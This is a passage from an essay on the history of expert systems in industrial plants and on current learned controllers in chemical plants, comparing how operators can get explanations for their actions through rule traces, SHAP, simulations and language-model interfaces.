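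The plant then keeps the knowledge but loses the trace, unless the programmer writes a substitute. Shell users in a survey cited by Nurminen and colleagues rated an explanation facility and the ability to embed the shell in other software among the most critical features. Nokia's developers still gave up their special tools, partly because most of these were closed systems that did not work well with ordinary programming tools. Explanations were apparently not valuable enough to justify keeping the special tools. A better explanation facility might have delayed such moves, but they saved money and often made the programs faster, so it is hard to call them failures.

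### Why the record is hard to read

Companies had reasons to conceal their best results as well as their worst. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that secrecy increased as a project came closer to giving a company a competitive advantage, and that the people they visited could talk most freely about their simplest applications. Few engineers write articles about their failures, because failures are embarrassing. The published record therefore leaves out some of the most and least successful programs, and there is no way to tell which omission is larger.

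Szladow's Canadian catalogue omits many systems. It lists 73 for the whole iron and steel industry, but Nippon Steel alone reported developing more than 70. The catalogue excluded confidential systems and any that had not been implemented or tested in industry. Its site counts are also rough. LINKman's 55 plants and Lafarge's 25 add up to 80, but Szladow gives a worldwide total of 65 for kilns.

Much of the other information came from suppliers. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) was an annual review in a newsletter for managers, and its editor admitted to a "less than scientific" method. He asked vendors about their sales, their customers and what they believed people were using their products for, then talked to selected user companies. Vendors know how many shells they have sold, but seldom how many went unused. Poor sales are not good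 evidence of failure either. Gill notes that the market reached only about a tenth of the predicted $4 billion, but this mainly shows that the forecast was wrong.

Changes of name also make survival harder to measure. By 2000, Process Engineering was describing AEGIS as an "embedded element" of a plant's automation and not as an artificial intelligence device, although the same article called it an expert system. A researcher who phones a plant to ask about an expert system from 1987 may be told that it is gone, even if its rules are still running in the control software. Such cases would cause a follow-up survey to overstate the losses.

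### Whether closed-loop systems lasted longer

The kiln controllers, which acted on the process directly, lasted longer than any of the advisory systems with a clear record. Direct control might have helped them last. According to Szladow, isolated expert systems often failed even when they worked, because staff did not accept them, but isolated projects that automated control often succeeded. The rules in those projects were part of the control system, so, unlike advice, they had an effect even without operators' support.

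The comparison is not a fair test, because kiln controllers also had small rule bases, similar customers, a supplier to maintain them and savings that appeared in the fuel bill, any of which could explain why they lasted. Advisory systems did not disappear quickly either. The COGSYS users' club was still meeting to discuss them around the end of the 1990s.

Successful advisory systems may also have become closed-loop, as Stanley expected. If, for example, 30 of 100 advisory systems were good enough to last ten years, and plants converted 20 of those 30 to closed-loop operation, all 20 closed-loop systems would still be in use ten years later, but only 10 of the 80 that remained advisory. Closed-loop operation would seem to make systems last longer, even though the plants had chosen the best systems for it.

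The available surveys do not show whether advisory or closed-loop systems lasted longer. Gill's totals do not separate the two types, and Szladow's catalogue does not record what happened to its systems after installation. A proper comparison would need to record how each system operated at first, any later change, and when it was removed. It would also need the hours operators left each closed-loop system switched on, because they could override these systems too, and a controller that was installed but usually off had not really survived.

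## Learned controllers in chemical plants and what their operators are told

A learned controller is trained on data or in simulation, so it has no rules for a program to print. By late 2026 a few refineries and chemical plants had AI systems moving valves directly, one of them since 2022. Published accounts of these plants describe how engineers limit the controllers and how operators can switch them off, but contain very little about the reasons for the controllers' actions. Researchers have built tools that explain learned controllers, but have tested these tools mostly in simulation and without operators.

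### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

The best-documented case is a column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since. To save steam, the operators wanted to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible while holding the liquid level steady. Sudden weather changes could upset this balance, and conventional control software could not correct for them. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa, the control-equipment maker that supplied the learned controller, sponsored the article, and nearly everything else published about the project comes from Yokogawa or its customer.

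The engineers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn higher rewards. They used a simulator of the plant because random valve movements on a working column would have been dangerous. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then tested the controller on past data, to see whether it was stable and what it did when problems had occurred, and afterwards on live data, to see whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global reports that the team went back to training if the controller's behaviour was hard to explain. Explanation therefore played a part at Yokkaichi mainly before the controller went into service, and mainly for engineers.

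For the next six months the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed its recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. If it made a recommendation every 15 minutes, they saw about 17,500. FALCON's operators, by comparison, saw six real faults in the program's first months. The Yokkaichi operators could judge the controller by its results far more often, at least in ordinary conditions, though six months may include few serious upsets.

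The controller then ran the two valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after almost a year of testing, during which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. The controller used 40 percent less steam than the operators had used to maintain the liquid level by hand. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years. Yokogawa calls the project a world first. The project was new in using a controller that learned, since expert systems had controlled cement kilns directly since the 1980s.

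Yokogawa also states that the same model remained usable after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. That would be a clear advantage over FALCON, whose rules went out of date whenever the plant changed. But Yokogawa's later account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that a new version of the model started up in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns.

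#### What the operators saw

Yokogawa names the software that provided the operators' screen during the trial but does not describe what the screen showed. It also lists "explainable operation" among the benefits of its method without saying who gets an explanation or what it contains.

According to an interview with the plant's production team, one member received several calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because "the AI could do things with the valves that they had not thought of". They were evidently told to leave it running, since nobody took over. It is unclear from the interview whether the callers were given a reason or only reassured. Yokogawa had little to gain from publishing this story, so it is more credible than the claim in the same interview that the controller is 100 percent reliable.

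Operators can stop the controller at any time and return to the distributed control system. Engineers have also limited its moves with rules, and the plant's ordinary alarms and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions) remain active. The team says the controller keeps the level within 5 percent of the target, and they are working on a model that would keep it within 2 percent. An operator can therefore know the controller's purpose, its limits and how to switch it off without knowing why it has just closed a valve.

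Switching off the controller is a good safeguard only if somebody can still do its job by hand. Amazu and colleagues warn that long periods of monitoring leave operators out of touch with a process when the automation fails and they suddenly have to act. An operator who joined the Yokkaichi team in 2023 may never have adjusted those two valves every 15 minutes. The production team suggests that people can learn new techniques by watching the controller. That is possible, but an operator who copies an unusual move without understanding the reason for it will not know when to stop using it.

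### Other refineries and chemical plants

Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated controllers based on the same algorithm were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant introduced them in three phases. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* notes that a detailed evaluation was still under way. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the unit used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5 percent less electricity.

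The most ambitious system may be the one Preferred Networks and ENEOS developed for ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery. *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (Preferred Networks, 2024) reports that this AI system has run the crude oil distillation unit there continuously since January 2024. The unit has 24 key operating factors and 930 sensors (ENEOS, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*), and the system adjusts 13 valves at the same time (Indian Chemical News, *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation*, 2024). At DuPont, Skeirik had made his supervisory system readable by letting it change only one thing at a time and log the reason. A log of 13 simultaneous changes would be much harder to follow, because the reason for each may depend on the other 12.

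Several announcements from 2026 are harder to assess because they are companies' descriptions of their own products and plans, and they give little idea of how much an operator still does. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announces a product for the chemical company Borouge International, some thirty years after Honeywell began work on AEGIS. In November, Evonik described how AI was saving energy at its Oxeno business. PR Newswire's *中控技术TPT获人民日报报道 赋能京博石化迈向AI驱动自主运行* (2026) presents the Chinese company Jingbo Petrochemical as moving towards AI-driven autonomous operation.

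Chemical plants that use learned controllers are still rare. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a persistent gap between reinforcement learning's successes in simulation and its use in industry, perhaps because many of the algorithms need so much data.

### From measurements to a valve move

A neural network, the most common kind of learned controller, calculates a control move from measurements by multiplying and adding. Suppose a very small, invented network controls the steam valve of a column that also uses waste heat. The liquid level is 3 points below target, and the waste heat is equivalent to 2 tonnes of steam an hour more than normal.

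```
Unit 1  =  1.0 x 3  +  1.5 x 2  -  4.0   =    2.0
Unit 2  =  0.5 x 3  -  1.0 x 2           =   -0.5,  replaced by 0

Cut in valve opening  =  0.8 x 2.0  +  0.4 x 0  =  1.6 points
```

The controller closes the valve from 42.0 to 40.4 percent. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Training adjusted the seven constants, such as 1.5 and 0.8, until the controller's moves earned a high reward. A practical network may have many thousands of such constants. Yokogawa's algorithm uses kernels instead of layers of units. The kernels compare the current measurements with samples from training, but the algorithm's output also comes from weighted sums.

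In the rules for the flooded column, one step in the program's reasoning was a conclusion that an engineer had named "the column is flooding". In the learned controller, the corresponding step is "Unit 1 = 2.0". An engineer could reasonably guess that Unit 1 responds to a low level combined with spare heat, because there are only two inputs. In a network with hundreds of inputs and thousands of units, most of the intermediate numbers have no obvious meaning, and although the program can print every step, the printout will not contain a rule.

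### Records, later accounts and predictions

For a rule-based program, a trace both recorded the computation and explained it, since the program worked with statements that people had written. A learned controller separates these two functions. Its operators could receive a record of the computation, an account that other software works out afterwards, or a prediction of what the move will do:

| | Example | Can it misdescribe the controller? |
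|---|---|---|
| Record of the computation | Unit 1 = 2.0 | No, if it is complete and comes from the right version |
| Later account | "Low level contributed 1.1 points of the cut" | Yes |
| Prediction | "The level will be on target in 20 minutes" | It says nothing about how the controller chose the move, but may be wrong about its next ones |

A complete record must include more than the current readings, because some controllers have a memory and can make different moves from the same readings depending on what came before. The record must also identify the version of the network, because the constants change whenever engineers retrain it. Even a complete record is of little use in the control room, and it will contain faulty sensor readings as well as good ones.

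#### Two accounts that disagree

The later account in the table comes from SHAP, a widely used method that divides an output among the inputs. It asks what the network would do if some of the inputs were normal. The network above makes no cut when both inputs are normal. It cuts the steam by 0.6 points if only the level is low, by nothing if only the waste heat is high, and by 1.6 if both are abnormal. SHAP averages the effect of each input over the two orders in which they could be added:

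```
Low level:          (0.6 + 1.6) / 2           =  1.1 points
Extra waste heat:   (0.0 + (1.6 - 0.6)) / 2   =  0.5 points
```

The arithmetic is correct and the parts add up to 1.6. But without the extra heat the cut would have been 0.6 points, while an operator who reads that the low level contributed 1.1 points will naturally assume it would have been 1.1.

Another common method measures sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The cut grows by 0.8 points for each further point of lost level and by 1.2 for each further tonne of waste heat. By this measure the waste heat looks more important, whereas the level ranks first under SHAP. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things, but a display headed "main reasons for this move" would hide that difference.

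A later account can also take the form of rules. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) builds on a method that derives if-then fuzzy rules from a model's inputs and outputs alone. In the example, it might produce "if the level is low and waste heat is high, then cut the steam". The kiln controller used rules like this to calculate the fuel, but the network contains no such rule. The derived rule summarises how the network behaved in the situations the software tried. Even if it is accurate for those, it may be inaccurate during an upset, when the readings are unlike anything the software tried.

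#### Predictions from a simulator

A prediction avoids this difficulty because, like EPAK's, it describes the plant, and an operator can check it. It may still mislead the operator about the controller. If the simulator holds the valve at 40.4 percent for 20 minutes but the controller will move it again in five, the operator will see a forecast of something that won't happen. Engineers can prevent this by running the actual controller inside the simulation.

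As with EPAK, the prediction is not an independent check if the engineers also trained the controller on the simulator. If the simulator underestimates how quickly rain cools the column, the controller will learn to react too slowly, and the simulator will predict that the slow reaction is enough.

### Recent attempts to explain learned controllers

#### Compressed air

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a neural network to run the compressors that supply a factory with compressed air. Compressed air is not a chemical process, but the task resembles the one at Yokkaichi, since the controller has to hold a quantity steady while saving energy. It received a negative reward made up of three costs:

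```
reward = -(electricity cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty)
```

The pressure penalty rises in proportion to the excess over a reference pressure, and the switching penalty applies when a compressor turns on and off more often than its manufacturer allows. The reward function containing these penalties is the closest thing a learned controller has to a justification. Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped to develop Yokogawa's algorithm, says the design of the reward is the key to reinforcement learning. But the reward explains only what the engineers wanted, and the finished controller may not achieve it. A trained network can choose a move without its reward function, whereas COOKER checked its goals on every cycle.

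Bezold and colleagues examined the network in three ways. They calculated sensitivities, calculated SHAP values, and tested whether the network responded sensibly to artificial situations, often extreme ones that had not occurred in training. For instance, they could raise the tank pressure step by step and check when each compressor switched off. These tests give more direct evidence and less of a summary than the other two methods, and an operator could understand the results without knowing any mathematics.

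The network's choices depended mainly on the tank pressure and the demand forecast, and less on the state of individual compressors. In simulation, the network used about 4 percent less energy than the controller installed at the real site. The researchers judged its behaviour physically plausible. Operators had no part in any of the study's four steps, so the study offers no evidence that the explanations would help them. The researchers want more work on rare situations before anyone uses such a controller where safety depends on it.

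#### Asking questions in plain language

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) revived MYCIN's idea that users should be able to ask the program questions. They trained a controller on a standard test problem with four connected water tanks. Two pumps feed the tanks, and the controller sets the pump voltages to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. Each pump affects both levels, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

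A user types a question, and a large language model chooses a tool to answer it. One tool uses a version of SHAP to show which measurements influenced the controller's move. Another runs a simulation forward and divides the expected reward into its parts, so the user can see which level the controller is likely to correct first. The remaining tools answer "what if" and "why not" questions about a different voltage, a different style of control or a different controller. The language model then describes the resulting graphs in text.

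The questions about style are the most original. An operator may ask why the controller isn't more conservative, and the program has to turn that word into numbers. It does so with a smoothing factor α:

```
new voltage = last new voltage
              + α x (controller's voltage - last new voltage)
```

Suppose the controller raised the voltage from 4.0 to 6.0 and kept it there. With α = 0.3, the conservative version goes to 4.6, then 5.02, then 5.31. The program simulates both versions and compares the levels. In one of the paper's examples, the level in the first tank initially moved the wrong way, which would puzzle an operator. When the user asked about the opposite behaviour, the simulation showed that it would fix the problem in the first tank but worsen it in the second, and make control poorer overall. The user could not have got that answer from a rule trace, although EPAK's operators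 could have tried something similar.

With the GPT-4.1 language model, the program chose the right tool for about 97 percent of 90 test questions. This figure measures whether the program identified the type of question, and an explanation can be wrong or useless even when it comes from the right tool. The researchers generated the questions themselves, judged the explanations by examining a few examples, and reported no test with operators. They did check for one source of error. The language model sometimes wrote code for an alternative controller that did not do what the user had asked, and adding a second role to find and correct such mistakes greatly reduced the failures.

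The text adds another layer where an explanation can go wrong. The network makes the move, SHAP summarises the network, and the language model summarises SHAP's output. Huuskonen's worry about separate explanation models applies here too, since the language model could have written a fluent paragraph about coupling between the tanks using only the description of the plant.

#### Explaining a controller that is not learned

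*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) studied model predictive control, a conventional method that predicts the process with a mathematical model and calculates the best sequence of moves within set limits. Operators also find this method hard to understand, but its calculation includes a number for each limit that shows how strongly the limit affected the result. For example, if a minimum temperature kept the controller from using less steam, the number for that limit shows this.

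Their method combines these numbers with knowledge of the plant's physics and patterns in past data. On a greenhouse, a building and a chemical process, its explanations were 53 percent more accurate than those of LIME, a general method that, like SHAP, needs only inputs and outputs. Leaving out any one of the three sources of evidence made the method 32 to 37 percent less accurate. Experts validated the explanations, but they may not have been operators. The 53 percent is also a relative improvement, so readers can infer little from it about how often an explanation is right. If LIME were right 40 percent of the time, this method would be right 61 percent of the time. Still, the result suggests that explanations improve when software can use what the controller calculated, as a rule trace did.

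#### When the panel withholds a suggestion

Participants in the formaldehyde-plant experiments did see a learned controller's suggestions, but Abbas and colleagues describe a safeguard that limited what the panel displayed. A separate model, which experts had built from the plant's physical equations, calculated a sensible range for each setting. The panel displayed the learned controller's exact value only if it fell within that range. For example, if the range for a valve was 40 to 50 percent, a suggestion of 46 appeared as 46, but a suggestion of 57 appeared only as "40 to 50".

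This precaution is reasonable and resembles the limits at Yokkaichi. But it also removes the suggestions that most need an explanation, and the participant does not learn that the two models disagreed. The experts' model may have been wrong about the plant, in which case the value of 57 was a useful warning.

The same research group has since turned to predicting how well operators will perform. Abbas and colleagues propose using records of alarms and an operator's actions to predict whether the operator will cope and, if not, suggesting that the system take over. Amazu and colleagues, in the later study, used similar records to predict success and failure. If such a program ever prompts an operator to hand over control, the operator will want a reason for that too.

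### Whether expert systems are a fair comparison

Some researchers draw lessons for current AI from expert systems. *Beyond Black-Box AI* (2025), on dementia care, takes three lessons from MYCIN and a program that interpreted pathology reports. A system should take account of context, experts should be able to correct its knowledge piece by piece, and users should be able to trace a conclusion to the conditions behind it. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), on a form of logic programming, similarly argues that people find rules easier to understand than neural networks.

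These are good arguments for using rules where they work, but they help less with a controller that has none. Such a controller is hard to correct one piece at a time. If an engineer thinks the example network reacts too strongly to waste heat and lowers the constant 1.5 to 1.2, every move that involves Unit 1 will change, including the good ones. One way around this is to have the learning adjust something people can already read. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) starts with the written recipe and simple control loops that many chemical plants use, and learns only their settings. The steps remain familiar, though perhaps nobody will know why the best temperature for step 3 is 71 °C.

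The main difference between expert systems and learned controllers, and the first argument against comparing them, is where their knowledge comes from. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that expert systems depended on people to supply their rules and could not learn from data. It also credits them with sound conclusions and optimal decisions, which is too generous given DuPont's false alarms. An operator who disliked a rule could find the person who had written it, and that person could usually work out a reason. When a learned controller makes a move that nobody had thought of, nobody may know why. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which includes tests on a real system, warns that even a controller that performs well may run equipment so differently from the familiar rules that operators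 are less willing to accept it, which fits the telephone calls at Yokkaichi.

The second difference is that a learned controller can move a valve itself. Most expert systems in process plants only gave advice, so an operator could read the explanation before the valve moved. When the controller moves the valve, the explanation comes afterwards unless the controller announces its moves in advance. An operator can use a later explanation to decide whether to leave the controller on, but not to prevent the move.

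Both differences have exceptions. RESCU was most valuable when it departed from the standard procedure, and the kiln controllers acted directly for decades. The learned controller at Yokkaichi was used to give advice for six months before it acted directly. Operators also had to work with opaque controllers long before there were learned ones. Foxboro's self-tuning controller was one example, and *Explainable Control Framework (XCF)* notes that complex mathematics makes other conventional controllers hard for engineers and operators to follow too.

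The loss of the rule trace may also matter less than it seems. PITCH EXPERT's users seldom wanted the full chain of rules, and a trace lacked the justifications that people found more persuasive. However, operators have lost an explanation that was easy to produce and could not misdescribe the program. SHAP can show that a move depended heavily on the level, but it may misrepresent how, as the example shows.

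How well the comparison works depends on the controller's job. The Yokkaichi controller makes small, frequent moves within narrow limits, and its operators can judge it by the level and the steam bill, as cement companies could judge a kiln controller by its fuel use. The operators came to accept it, though no published evidence shows that it gave them reasons. FALCON and AEGIS are a closer match for an AI system that diagnoses rare faults or takes over during an upset. Operators of such a system will have few earlier cases to judge it by, and they will not be able to tell from 17,500 uneventful valve settings whether to believe it.
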